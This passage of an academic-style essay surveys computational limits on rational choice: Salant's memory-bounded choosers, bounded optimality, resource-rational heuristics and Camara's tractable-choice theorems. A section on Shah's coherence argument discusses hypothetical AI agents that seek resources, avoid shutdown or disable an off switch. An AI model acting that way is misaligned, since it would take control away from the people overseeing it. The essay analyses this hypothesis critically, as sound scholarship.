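The theorem also doesn't automatically extend to expected utility, which restricts the utility function further. Suppose a fair coin will decide which tickets pay out. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails costs 40 cents. Someone buys 10 heads tickets and 5 tails tickets for $8. A single purchase can't be inconsistent with itself, so some utility function over combinations of tickets explains it. But 5 heads tickets and 10 tails tickets would have given the same even chance of $10 or $5 for only $7. Nobody who thinks the coin is fair, likes money and maximizes expected utility would make this purchase.

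Echenique sets out the stronger conditions that expected utility requires. Roughly, an agent who dislikes risk should have more money in the states where money is cheap relative to the state's probability. If the observer doesn't know the buyer's beliefs, however, the purchase is again consistent with expected utility. It is optimal for someone who thinks heads has a 75 percent chance and who has logarithmic utility for money. By contrast, the economist Modibo Camara has since proved theorems about choice under risk in which requiring choices to be tractable does restrict the utility functions that can fit them.

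### Choosing with very little memory

The discussion so far has taken the agent's choices as given. A separate question is whether limited resources push an agent toward choices that some utility function fits. The economist Yuval Salant gave two answers that seem to conflict.

Salant (2003), in *Limited Computational Resources Favor Rationality*, considers rules that pick one option from every set drawn from a finite collection. Such a rule is rationalizable, meaning that some utility function explains it, if an option chosen from a set is also chosen from every smaller set that contains it. Salant separately measures how much memory and how much computing power a rule needs. By both measures, the rules that need the least are exactly the rationalizable ones, and most others need much more. This suggests that an agent with limited memory or computing power has a reason to be consistent.

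People's choices often depend on the order in which they see the options. In 1981 American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 percent of the time, and some flight on the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. If someone's choice depends on the order of the list, no strict ranking of the flights fits their behavior. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, starts from this evidence and shows why choosing by list order might save effort.

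In this model, a simple machine reads a list one option at a time. After each option it either stops and chooses, or moves into one of a fixed number of internal states, which are its only memory of what it has read. When the list ends, it has to choose. Salant measures a rule's complexity by the smallest number of states a machine needs to follow it.

With four flights, numbered from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best, a satisficer that accepts flight 3 or 4 needs only one state. It keeps reading until it meets an acceptable flight, and if it never does, it takes the last one. A maximizer needs three states. It can start in a state that means "nothing better than flight 1 so far," and it needs one more state each to remember flights 2 and 3. It doesn't need a state for flight 4, because it can stop as soon as it sees that one. With n options, a maximizer needs n − 1 states.

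Salant proves that every rule with fewer states than this shows order effects. A machine with too few states may stop immediately on either of two different opening options, in which case it chooses whichever comes first. Otherwise, two different opening options, a and b, must leave it in the same state. If it always chose a over b, it would choose a from the list (a, b). It would then also choose a from the list (b, b), which doesn't contain a. By the same argument, it can't always choose b over a, so its choice between them must depend on their order.

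Rules that ignore the order of the options but fit no utility function need more memory than maximizing does. For example, a polite guest who always takes the second-best piece of cake has to remember both the best and the second-best piece so far, whereas a maximizer remembers only the best. This agrees with the 2003 result, in which the input to a rule is a set. A set has no order, so that model leaves out the order-based rules that need less memory than maximizing. An agent can use those rules when it meets its options one after another.

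Salant also works out the best rule for an agent that wants high expected utility but has only a few memory states. The agent should rank a handful of pivotal options exactly and compare the others with a threshold, which rises whenever a better pivotal option appears. An option usually has a better chance of being chosen if it comes early. One that the agent would have passed over in the middle of the list may be chosen if it comes last, and adding options can make the final choice worse. Making the best use of a small memory can therefore lead an agent to choices that no ranking of the options explains.

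Counting states leaves out most of what makes the consumer's problem hard. With 50 products, a machine that read through all 2⁵⁰ bundles would need about 10¹⁵ states. But it could record the best bundle so far in 50 bits, one per product, so it would need very little memory but about 10¹⁵ steps. Salant says that the measure ignores other difficulties, such as finding out which options are available.

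A utility function can fit even the satisficer's choices if an observer treats a flight's position on the list as part of what the satisficer cares about. Suppose no list has more than 400 flights. Let an acceptable flight have a utility of 1,000 minus its position, and an unacceptable flight a utility equal to its position. The first acceptable flight then always has the highest utility, or the last flight does if none is acceptable.

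### A utility function over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes this kind of redescription as far as it will go. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of observations and actions. Let h be a history and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

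This function gives the agent 1 at every step for doing what it would have done anyway and less for anything else, so the agent maximizes it. The same construction works for any policy. For example, no smoothly rising utility function for money fits the quarter-rule agent once the odds vary, but a function that gives 1 for following the quarter rule does.

The construction needs a change if an agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off on its third step. If it earned 1 for each step on which it followed the policy, it could earn more by staying on at the third step and obeying afterward. The function therefore has to give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. The robot can then earn at most 3, which it gets by switching itself off on the third step.

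The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule out the construction. As Shah explains, most of them concern lotteries, and an agent that knows which history each action leads to isn't choosing among lotteries. The axioms then require only that the agent's preferences over histories be transitive. Ranking each history the agent chooses above the ones it rejects meets that requirement.

Shah gives three examples of agents that fit a utility function but have no goals in the ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A," and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. There is no particular way to exploit them, and it is hard to say what exploiting a twitching robot would mean. Such an agent could in principle be intelligent, if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no influence on its actions. Shah agrees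 that nobody would build one. But the coherence argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what developers want.

Much of the worry about expected-utility maximizers concerns what they would do to achieve their goals. An agent that wants to achieve almost anything in the world has some reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help it succeed. Shah points out that Omohundro derived these tendencies by assuming that an AI system has goals it tries to achieve by acting in the world. Describing a system as maximizing some utility function doesn't imply that it has such goals, so that description alone gives no reason to predict that the system will seek resources or resist shutdown.

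What an observer can predict about the twitching robot depends on which utility function the observer picks. Suppose that the robot could disable its off switch by pressing a button, and that it never does. An agent maximizing its lifetime number of twitches would press the button, so that function doesn't fit the robot. A function that rewards the robot for following its policy does fit, but the observer can't use it to predict what the robot will do about an off switch without first checking the policy.

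Shah similarly argues that a small error in a powerful system's utility function need not be catastrophic, though many people expect it to be. If a function over histories wrongly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, the result is only a sore toe. The danger comes from errors in a goal that drives the system's behavior, and the fact that some utility function fits the behavior doesn't establish that there is such a goal.

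The computational difficulty of maximizing expected utility is no objection to a description this permissive. An agent maximizes Shah's function by doing whatever it does, so maximizing it takes exactly as much computation as running the agent. This holds for a slow planner, a hasty one and an agent that acts at random. Because it holds for any agent, learning that a system maximizes such a function gives us no new information about the system.

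### Replies that restrict the function

Few critics dispute the construction. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes behavior that an observer can rationalize from behavior that is coherent given the agent's actual preferences. An observer could explain the behavior of the professor who paid $60 to trade contracts in a circle by supposing that the professor loves paperwork. But if the professor actually wants money and rank, the trades are still a waste, and the professor still has a reason to stop.

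Grace's distinction is a good answer for agents that have preferences apart from their choices. An economist who treats utility purely as a summary of choices can't use it, because on that view the professor has no "actual" preferences that the invented ones could misrepresent. As in Thornley's ice cream example, whether a circle of trades is a mistake depends on what the agent was trying to get, so the coherence argument depends more on what goes on inside an agent than it first appeared to.

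Another reply is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the state of the world when the agent has finished. Two histories that end in the same state must then have the same utility. This rules out the love of paperwork, since the professor ends with the original contract and $60 less. The reply works only if the description of the outcome is coarse enough. If the final state includes a complete log of what the agent did, no two histories end in the same state, and Shah's construction works again.

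Shah accepts that the axioms are more interesting when they apply to states, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be about states. Utility functions over states also leave out things that people value. If two histories end with everyone equally well off, but somebody broke a promise in one of them, many people would care about the difference.

Defenders of the coherence argument answer that training supplies the missing reason. Developers often grade a system on results, such as whether a program works or a game ends in a win, so training should weaken any tendency to go in circles. This seems right for systems trained mainly on results, and it supports the coherence argument. But it relies on a claim about the training method, which is the kind of additional premise that Shah said the argument needs.

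Restricting utility to outcomes also makes the hardness results apply again. Suppose a delivery robot's utility depends only on how soon it returns with every parcel delivered. It faces a version of the travelling-salesman problem, and if it plans quickly, it will sometimes take a route that isn't the shortest. An observer can restore a perfect fit by supposing that the robot's utility also depends on which streets it takes, but this counts the route as part of the outcome and so drops the restriction. Otherwise, the observer can keep the original utility function and accept that the robot only roughly maximizes it.

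### Preferring simple functions

Another restriction is to prefer simple utility functions to complicated ones. Shah suggests that if a system contains an explicit utility function, the function must be fairly simple, and that simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior. On this view, a system that computes expected utilities is more worrying than one whose behavior merely fits some utility function, because the computation is evidence that its function is simple.

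A goal is much simpler than the behavior it explains. "One point for every action that begins with A" is about as simple as a utility function can be, but it is no shorter than a description of what the agent does, so it explains nothing. "One point for winning, none for losing" is equally short, but together with the rules of chess it accounts for a strong program's moves in a vast number of positions. Describing those moves without mentioning winning would take a long program or an enormous table.

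A short goal can lead to complicated behavior because the agent has to work out which actions achieve it. For some goals, such as finding the cheapest adequate diet, this is tractable, so describing the agent by its goal can be both informative and exact. If achieving the goal is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no fast agent maximizes the short utility function on every input. The observer then has to choose between a short function that fits approximately and a longer one that also covers the agent's mistakes.

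An observer who wants the simplest function also faces computational limits, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of every body of data. Economists often simplify by assuming that a consumer's preferences within one group of goods, such as foods, don't depend on what the consumer buys outside it. A computer can quickly check whether a record of purchases fits some utility function, but checking whether it fits one with this structure is NP-hard.

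## The case that expected utility should judge programs, not acts

Even if no fast agent can pick the best option from every menu, one can still ask which fast agent does best overall. This position uses expected utility to judge an agent's whole procedure for choosing instead of each choice. A delivery robot that sometimes takes a needlessly long route can still count as optimal if no other program its computer could run would do better on average.

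### The best program for a machine

The usual definition comes from the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

"Argmax" means whichever program makes V largest. E is a set of environments that the agent might face, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of having the machine run the program there:

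V(l, M, E) = p(E₁)·U(l, M, E₁) + p(E₂)·U(l, M, E₂) + …

Here U is the utility of the entire history that results when M runs l in that environment. The world keeps changing while the program computes, so slowness lowers V without a separate penalty for computation time.

Perfect rationality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, maximizes the same quantity over every possible mapping from observations to actions, including those that no program on M could carry out in time. For example, a chess program could in principle search to the end of the game and find a perfect move, but it would lose on time first. Bounded optimality requires only the best of the programs that fit the machine. Eight megabytes of memory is about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. That number has about 20 million digits but is finite, so at least one program must have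 the best expected score against a given set of opponents, although nobody knows which.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an agent should maximize expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian read this as requiring the best deliberation for each decision. But working out how long to think also takes thought, and can be harder than the decision itself. Judging the whole program avoids this problem, because V already reflects any time the program spends planning its own thinking.

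One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. Suppose it has three reading rules, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. If the machine hasn't finished reading by then, it fails to sort the current letter.

| Rule | Time needed | Chance of being right | Chance of finishing | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 20% | 80% | 16% |
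| B | 5 seconds | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 7 seconds | 70% | 30% | 21% |

Rule B is the best of the three, although C is more accurate. If letters always came eight seconds apart, C would be best. The machine can also run several rules in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with 40 neural networks to choose from, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network, on the same hardware.

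The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer, so the sorting machine doesn't need to contain one.

### A price for thinking

The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt the definition to people. They break a life into separate decisions and give each way of thinking an explicit cost. The resource-rational heuristic for a decision is

h* = argmax ( E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of using h] ), over all heuristics h that the brain can carry out

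Examining options takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may sensibly take the second without looking at the rest if all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75. Researchers now describe the reasoning of language models in a similar way. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines the quantity to maximize as task performance plus a weight times computational efficiency.

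*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a guessing game in which such a cost can change the best choice. A player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If computing is free, the player should test the number, however long it is, and collect $2.

Now suppose the number is between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, and that running a program long enough to test it costs $2. Testing and answering then earns nothing. A program that always says "composite" has no computing cost and is right about 97 percent of the time, but it loses about $27 on average because of the occasional $1,000 penalty. The best program passes every time and earns $1.

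More generally, a test that costs c dollars earns 2 − c dollars, which beats the $1 for passing when c is less than 1. If numbers of all lengths can come up and longer ones cost more to test, the best program tests the short ones and passes on the rest. A cheap test that sometimes errs may also be good enough. If it costs nothing and errs with probability e, it earns 2 − 1002e dollars on average, which is more than $1 as long as it errs less than about once in a thousand times.

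Primality testing is tractable, so this example doesn't depend on NP-hardness. Even an easy calculation can cost more than its answer is worth.

Passing is never the best act for any particular number, because saying "prime" or "composite," whichever is correct, earns $2 and takes no more computing than passing. The best program, which always passes, therefore takes an inferior act every time. For each number some trivial program would do better, but no feasible program does better across all of them, since a table of the right answers would need about 6 × 10²⁹ rows.

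To compare programs by expected utility, an agent needs beliefs about what each program will output and how long it will take. These are mathematical facts, and standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) therefore allows an agent to give some probability to "impossible" states in which a composite number is prime.

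They also show that information can be valuable solely because it saves computation. Suppose a safe contains a secret number, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so those digits are worthless by the standard way of valuing information. But knowing them cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and most people who wanted the secret would pay for that.

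### Why the best program can violate the axioms

A variation on the guessing game shows how a bounded-optimal agent can make choices that no ranking of its options explains. Suppose a number has a 50% chance of being prime, and testing it costs $3. The player can take a sure $6 or bet on "prime," which pays $10 if correct and nothing otherwise. A player who tests first can bet when the number is prime and take the $6 when it isn't, which averages $8, or $5 after paying for the test. The best program therefore skips the test and takes the $6.

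If a second bet pays $10 when the number is composite, a player who tests is sure to win $10, or $7 after the cost of the test. The best program now runs the test and bets on "prime" if the number is prime. With the same number and only the first two options, the best program would have taken the $6. The player therefore seems to prefer $6 to the bet on "prime" when choosing from the shorter menu, but the bet to $6 when choosing from the longer one.

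Lieder and Griffiths cite a general result of this kind by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. In their 2015 model, agents divide limited attention as well as possible, and adding an option can make them more likely to choose an existing one.

An agent's best choice can also depend on what it already has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, newly hired professors chose them much more often than professors who already had a plan did. Halpern and Pass explain this by the effort of comparing plans. A professor with an acceptable plan may do best not to look at the new ones, while a new colleague with the same tastes has to study the options and may find something better.

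The axioms still hold for preferences among programs, since the agent ranks programs by a single number. As with the satisficer's flights, an observer could also restore consistency by treating "$10 after running a test" and "$10 without a test" as different outcomes, but the observer would need to know how much computing the agent did.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that one can make any strategy optimal by assuming a large enough penalty for switching to another, much as Shah's utility function fits any policy. They answer that people do stay with strategies they know to be inferior because changing is a bother. This answer is good only where someone can measure the penalty independently, for example in seconds or steps of computation.

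### Who finds the best program?

Applying expected utility to programs creates a new optimization problem, finding the best program. Halpern and Pass don't reduce their players' utility for the work of solving it. They assume that the players already know how every program performs, from experience or analysis. If an agent had to find its own program, it would need a second program to choose the first, and then a way to choose the second. Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues objected that optimization "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added."

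This regress does not undermine bounded optimality as a standard, because the best program exists whether or not anyone can find it. But it is a serious problem for the prediction that a real agent will run the best program, or one close to it.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem in their heads. They believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already produced good ways of making most decisions. Since those processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They also suggest that people use further heuristics to choose among their heuristics.

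Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They describe evolution's task as a computational problem. The input specifies the situations an animal will face, how good each action would be in each situation, and which kinds of mind are possible. The task is to find a mind whose actions reach a minimum average quality and whose use of resources stays below a maximum. They prove that this is NP-hard for resource-rational minds. It remains NP-hard even if the minimum quality is low, so requiring only minds that are good enough doesn't remove the difficulty. The same limit probably applies to randomized methods, so evolution's reliance on random mutation probably doesn't remove it either.

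They also prove that a mind that maximizes expected utility by brute force is easy to evolve, because its program is short. The program goes through every combination of actions and situations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. It works in every environment but would take far too long to run. A fast mind has to suit its particular environment, and finding one that does can take far too long. Either the agent does the hard work when it chooses, or the process that produced the agent does it beforehand.

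The theorem concerns a process that would succeed in every possible environment. Evolution had to succeed only in the environments that existed, and these may have been unusually easy. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in this way, though they point out that this doesn't yet explain anything. Their result therefore shows that evolution's involvement is not enough reason to believe that minds are resource-rational, but it doesn't show that evolution failed to make them so.

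### Training as the search for a program

For AI systems, training plays much of the role that Lieder and Griffiths assign to evolution, and it has similar limits. As *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) notes, Goel and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding the weights that best fit a set of training data is NP-hard for a common type of neural network. This is true even if the network has no hidden neurons (those between its input and output).

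In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw the much stronger conclusion that machine learning won't produce human-level AI in the foreseeable future, and that existing systems are only "decoys." They infer this from a proof about an imaginary engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer wants a program that matches human behavior slightly more often than chance would. They prove that no tractable method can reliably find such a program, even when one exists.

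Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is not about human behavior, because it requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behavior has much more structure than that. Someone's chess moves, for example, at least follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would rule out training a program to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although engineers have already done so. It would even rule out training a program to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

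Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the forecast about AI. The theorem shows only that no training method finds a good program for every task that has one, which Guerzhoy says was already well known. He adds that real learning methods favor some kinds of pattern over others, and may succeed because those patterns are common in the data. Convolutional networks, for instance, are especially well suited to images.

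Nobody has fully explained why training works as well as it does. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) write in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that neural networks can represent some functions that are quick to compute but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't learn in polynomial time. Yet networks learn practical tasks well. In the simplified type of network they studied, the difference between the hardest tasks and typical ones doesn't come from training getting stuck at settings that no small change would improve, even though much better ones exist elsewhere.

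### Settling for a good program

A designer needs only a good program, not the best one. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents, and thought that learning would play a large part in finding good designs. They proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

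This standard can be much easier to meet. Suppose an agent has to act at a moment it can't foresee, and its designer knows a good program for each fixed deadline. The agent can run the program for a one-second deadline, then those for two, four and eight seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Whenever it is interrupted, it will have finished a program designed for at least a quarter of the elapsed time. On a computer four times as fast, it will have finished one designed for at least the full elapsed time.

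Russell and Subramanian also proved that, in settings like the mail sorter, learning can produce a program nearly as good as the best one. Suppose each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule that takes the same time, and the designer's estimates of the rules' quality are off by at most 0.01. The program that looks best is then within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the truly best one. The theorem assumes that rules this good can be learned, and Rich and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume this in general.

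Still, a designer can often recognize a good program without a method that always finds one. Running a program on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks typically measures its success rate to within about one percentage point. If it does well, the difficulty of finding good programs is no reason to doubt the result. The test doesn't show how much better the best program would have been, or how this one would do on different kinds of tasks.

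This reply supports the prediction that training will produce capable systems, but it supports the coherence argument less strongly. If training favors programs with high total scores, it should remove an inconsistency when the losses it causes outweigh the computing needed to avoid them. When the computing outweighs the losses, a better-trained system may be less consistent, like the player who skips the test on the short menu and runs it on the long one.

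Current AI systems also don't seem close to making the best use of their computing time. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests language models on sets of problems that share one computing budget. Five of the six leading models covered more than half of the benchmark's problems, but only one of the six made resource-rational changes of strategy more than half the time.

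## Whether fast choices can be both consistent and good

The player who tested the number on one menu but not on the other gave up consistency to save $3. That conflict depended on an invented price for one calculation. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) shows that a conflict remains when any reasonably fast calculation is free and the agent chooses many things at once. For many goals, no fast agent can both choose consistently, so that a single utility function explains its choices on every menu, and guarantee itself any fixed share of the best possible payoff.

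### Many small choices at once

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such as the income from n assets or the quantities of n goods. A lottery makes the whole list depend on one random draw, so two assets, for example, may pay out always, sometimes, or never together.

The agent faces at least two kinds of menu. One contains just two lotteries. Another, a product menu, has a separate short list of alternatives for each component, and the agent picks one from each list. The agent has no budget constraint, so it can choose any combination. With 50 components and two alternatives for each, a product menu takes only 100 entries to describe but contains 2⁵⁰ lotteries.

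A choice rule is tractable if a computer can find its choice from every menu in polynomial time. It satisfies the expected-utility axioms if its choices from all menus maximize the expected value of a single continuous utility function. This function need not match what the agent wants. An agent that wants money but looks only at the first asset still satisfies the axioms, because its choices maximize the expected value of a function that counts only the first asset.

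A choice can be hard merely because it is described obscurely. In one of Camara's examples, a shipping company tells investors that it will make a profit if a certain travelling-salesman problem has a short enough route. Camara rules out such descriptions by having the menu list what each alternative pays for each range of the random draw.

The utility function stays fixed in this model and only the menu varies. Camara's results are therefore not open to the doubt about Gilboa and colleagues' result, which is that a person with one set of tastes may never face a hard problem.

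### Why hedging is hard

If nothing is uncertain and more is always better, choosing from a product menu is trivial, because the agent can take the largest number from each list. Under uncertainty, it also matters which alternatives succeed at the same time. Suppose an agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is the largest of the xᵢ. It can choose a ticket that wins an apple on heads or one that wins an apple on tails, and it has the same choice for a pear on the same coin toss. One heads ticket and one tails ticket guarantee a piece of fruit, while two heads tickets give only an even chance. An agent that judged each ticket separately would see no difference between these choices, because every ticket has the same chance of winning.

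With many tickets, finding the best hedge is as hard as MAX 2-SAT, a satisfiability puzzle where the goal is to make as many two-statement clauses true as possible. MAX 2-SAT is NP-hard, unlike deciding whether all the clauses can be true together.

Camara turns the puzzle into a menu by making each clause an equally likely state of the world. For each letter, the agent takes either a "true" or a "false" ticket. A ticket pays one piece of fruit in every state whose clause it makes true. Here is a small example with three letters and five clauses.

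| State | Clause | Tickets that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is true or b is true | a-true, b-true |
| 2 | a is false or c is true | a-false, c-true |
| 3 | b is false or c is false | b-false, c-false |
| 4 | a is false or c is false | a-false, c-false |
| 5 | a is false or b is false | a-false, b-false |

For each letter taken separately, the "false" ticket is better, because it pays in two or three states and the "true" ticket pays in only one. But the three "false" tickets all pay nothing in state 1, so together they give an 80 percent chance of fruit. The best choice replaces b-false with b-true. The agent then has fruit in every state, and its tickets correspond to the only solution that makes all five clauses true.

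For any such puzzle, the chance of getting fruit equals the share of clauses that are true. An agent that always picked the best tickets would therefore always solve the puzzle. If it were also fast, P would equal NP.

The odd fondness for a single piece of fruit isn't essential. Camara also works through an agent whose utility is the square of its total winnings. This agent would get 4 from a clause with two true statements and only 1 from a clause with one, so the simple translation fails. Camara repairs it by dividing each clause's state into three equally likely parts and changing what the tickets pay:

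- In the first part, a ticket pays about 0.82 if it makes its statement true.
- In the second part, the first letter's ticket pays 1 if it makes its statement false, and the second letter's ticket pays 1 if it makes its statement true.
- In the third part, these two roles swap.

A clause then contributes 14/9 on average if one or both of its statements are true, and 6/9 if neither is. So maximizing expected utility again means making as many clauses true as possible.

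### Symmetric goals and narrow bracketing

Camara's first theorem covers every utility function that is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't change when two components trade places. Assuming that P differs from NP, a tractable choice rule can maximize the expected value of such a function on every menu only if the function has the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + …

An agent with this utility function can choose the best alternative from each list without looking at the other lists. Camara calls this narrow choice bracketing, an extreme version of choice bracketing, which is splitting a large decision into parts and deciding each part separately. It reduces the search through 2⁵⁰ combinations to 50 comparisons. If f is easy to compute, narrow choice bracketing is also fast on every product menu. Every symmetric utility function thus makes the agent's problem either easy enough to solve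 by bracketing or NP-hard.

The proof depends on whether the agent cares if two components move together. In one gamble, a coin toss sets both components to a or both to b. In another, the coin decides which component gets a and which gets b. Each component has the same chances in both gambles. If the agent is indifferent between the two gambles for every a and b, whatever the other components pay, its utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each component. If it has a preference in even one case, Camara can use that preference to build menus that encode either MAX 2-SAT or its opposite, the problem of making as few clauses true as possible. Both problems are NP-hard.

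The theorem implies that a fast investor who cares only about total income can satisfy the axioms only by being neutral toward risk. Such an investor's utility has the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is a sum of separate terms only if f is a straight line. An investor could instead maximize √x₁ + √x₂ + …, which does allow bracketing. But this function assigns a utility of 1 to a dollar from one asset and 2 to 25 cents from each of four assets. Someone who cares only about total income has no reason to prefer the second, since both total a dollar.

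*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes Camara's result as "a computational rationale for narrow bracketing". People do bracket narrowly in experiments, but the theorem gives them a reason to do so only if they insist on satisfying the axioms, because otherwise they can use other fast methods.

### Goals that link some choices

Symmetry is plausible for income but not for groceries. In one of Camara's examples, a consumer chooses where to live and how much of several products to buy, such as gasoline and snow boots. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products, so the consumer can find the best quantity of each product separately for each city and then compare the cities. With 10 cities and 20 products that each come in five quantities, this takes about 1,000 evaluations, while checking every combination would take about 10¹⁵.

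Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent settles one component at a time, as a function of a few components it hasn't settled yet, and fills in the answers as it goes.

To find out how much interaction a fast agent can handle, Camara draws a graph with one node for each component. A line joins two nodes if the utility function can't be split into two parts, one ignoring the first component and the other ignoring the second. For the consumer, lines join the city to every product, but no line joins two products. For a risk-averse investor who cares about total income, lines join every pair of nodes.

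The relevant measure is the graph's Hadwiger number. This is the size of the largest set of nodes, all joined to one another, that one can produce by deleting nodes and merging joined pairs. A merged node keeps the lines of both originals. For example, a ring of six nodes contains no three that are all joined, but merging neighboring pairs turns it into a triangle, so its Hadwiger number is 3. The number is 2 for the consumer's graph, however many products there are, and n for the investor's.

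Camara proves in Theorem 2 that if a choice rule is tractable and satisfies the axioms, the Hadwiger number of its utility function grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. For example, it could be 10 for a thousand components and 20 for a million. Camara calls such functions Hadwiger separable. A symmetric function meets this condition only if it is a sum of separate terms, because its graph has either no lines or all of them.

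A merged group of components can stand for a single variable in a logic puzzle. Camara adds states that reward the members of a group for agreeing, with enough weight that they always agree in the best choice. A graph that merges into k nodes, all joined to one another, can then encode any MAX 2-SAT puzzle with k variables. Trying every solution to a puzzle with 20 variables takes about a million attempts, which is manageable for an agent that already has a million components to consider. But if k grows faster than the logarithm of n, the number of components, a fast agent would be solving large puzzles much faster than any known method can.

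Ruling out fast choices that are both consistent and good requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Theorem 2 relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which implies that satisfiability problems with three statements per clause take exponential time even for an algorithm given a hint. The hint may depend only on the input's length, and its size may grow at most polynomially with that length. Camara allows such hints because an agent may be adapted to menus of a certain size, perhaps by evolution.

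The hint can take any amount of computation to prepare, so Theorem 2 also applies to an agent that evolution or training has equipped in advance, as long as the agent doesn't carry too much information. This answers part of the defense that the hard computation was already done during training.

### A problem with the converse

Theorem 3 is meant to be the converse of Theorem 2. According to the theorem, if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to compute, dynamic choice bracketing maximizes it quickly on every product menu. The theorem needs no hardness assumption because it describes a method.

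This theorem appears to be wrong as the 2021 paper states it. Suppose the components are plots of land on a square grid, and utility is the sum of xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of neighboring plots. A grid can be drawn without crossing lines, and merging neighboring nodes in such a graph never produces five nodes that are all joined to each other, so the Hadwiger number is at most 4, however large the grid.

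Choosing the best option from a product menu on this grid can still be hard. Suppose that in each state only one pair of neighboring plots yields a payoff, and only if the agent has picked a particular alternative for both. One can then give any combination of neighboring picks any value by adjusting the probabilities of the states. This can encode NP-hard problems about maps, such as choosing as many towns as possible on a map whose roads never cross, with no two chosen towns directly connected.

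The gap seems to be in a step of the proof that treats settling a component like merging it with a neighbor. Settling a component can make all of its neighbors depend on one another, but merging it with one neighbor joins only that neighbor to the rest. Requiring low treewidth, the condition that makes exact inference in Bayesian networks tractable, would rule out large grids. Camara's step-by-step approach is fast if treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of n and no list of alternatives exceeds some fixed length.

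Neither Theorem 2 nor the theorem about doing well depends on Theorem 3. Camara's main claims have changed little since 2021. The project began with *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), and a later version of the paper became a chapter of a dissertation, *Complexity in Economic Theory* (2022). In the abstract of a November 2024 talk, *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2024) describes tractable choices that satisfy the axioms as "indistinguishable from choice bracketing". In 2026, Camara's website still listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so the published theorems may differ.

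### The trilemma

Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected square root of its total winnings. By Theorem 1, it can't do so quickly on every menu. It could instead maximize a simpler function, which would satisfy the axioms, or use a shortcut that fits no utility function. Theorem 4 compares the two by the share of the best possible payoff that each guarantees on every product menu.

The following menu shows what goes wrong with a simpler function. There are 100 components and 102 equally likely states. For each component, the agent chooses between a "shared" ticket and a "separate" ticket, either of which can pay $1. The shared tickets all pay in the same two states. Each separate ticket pays in one state, and no two pay in the same state.

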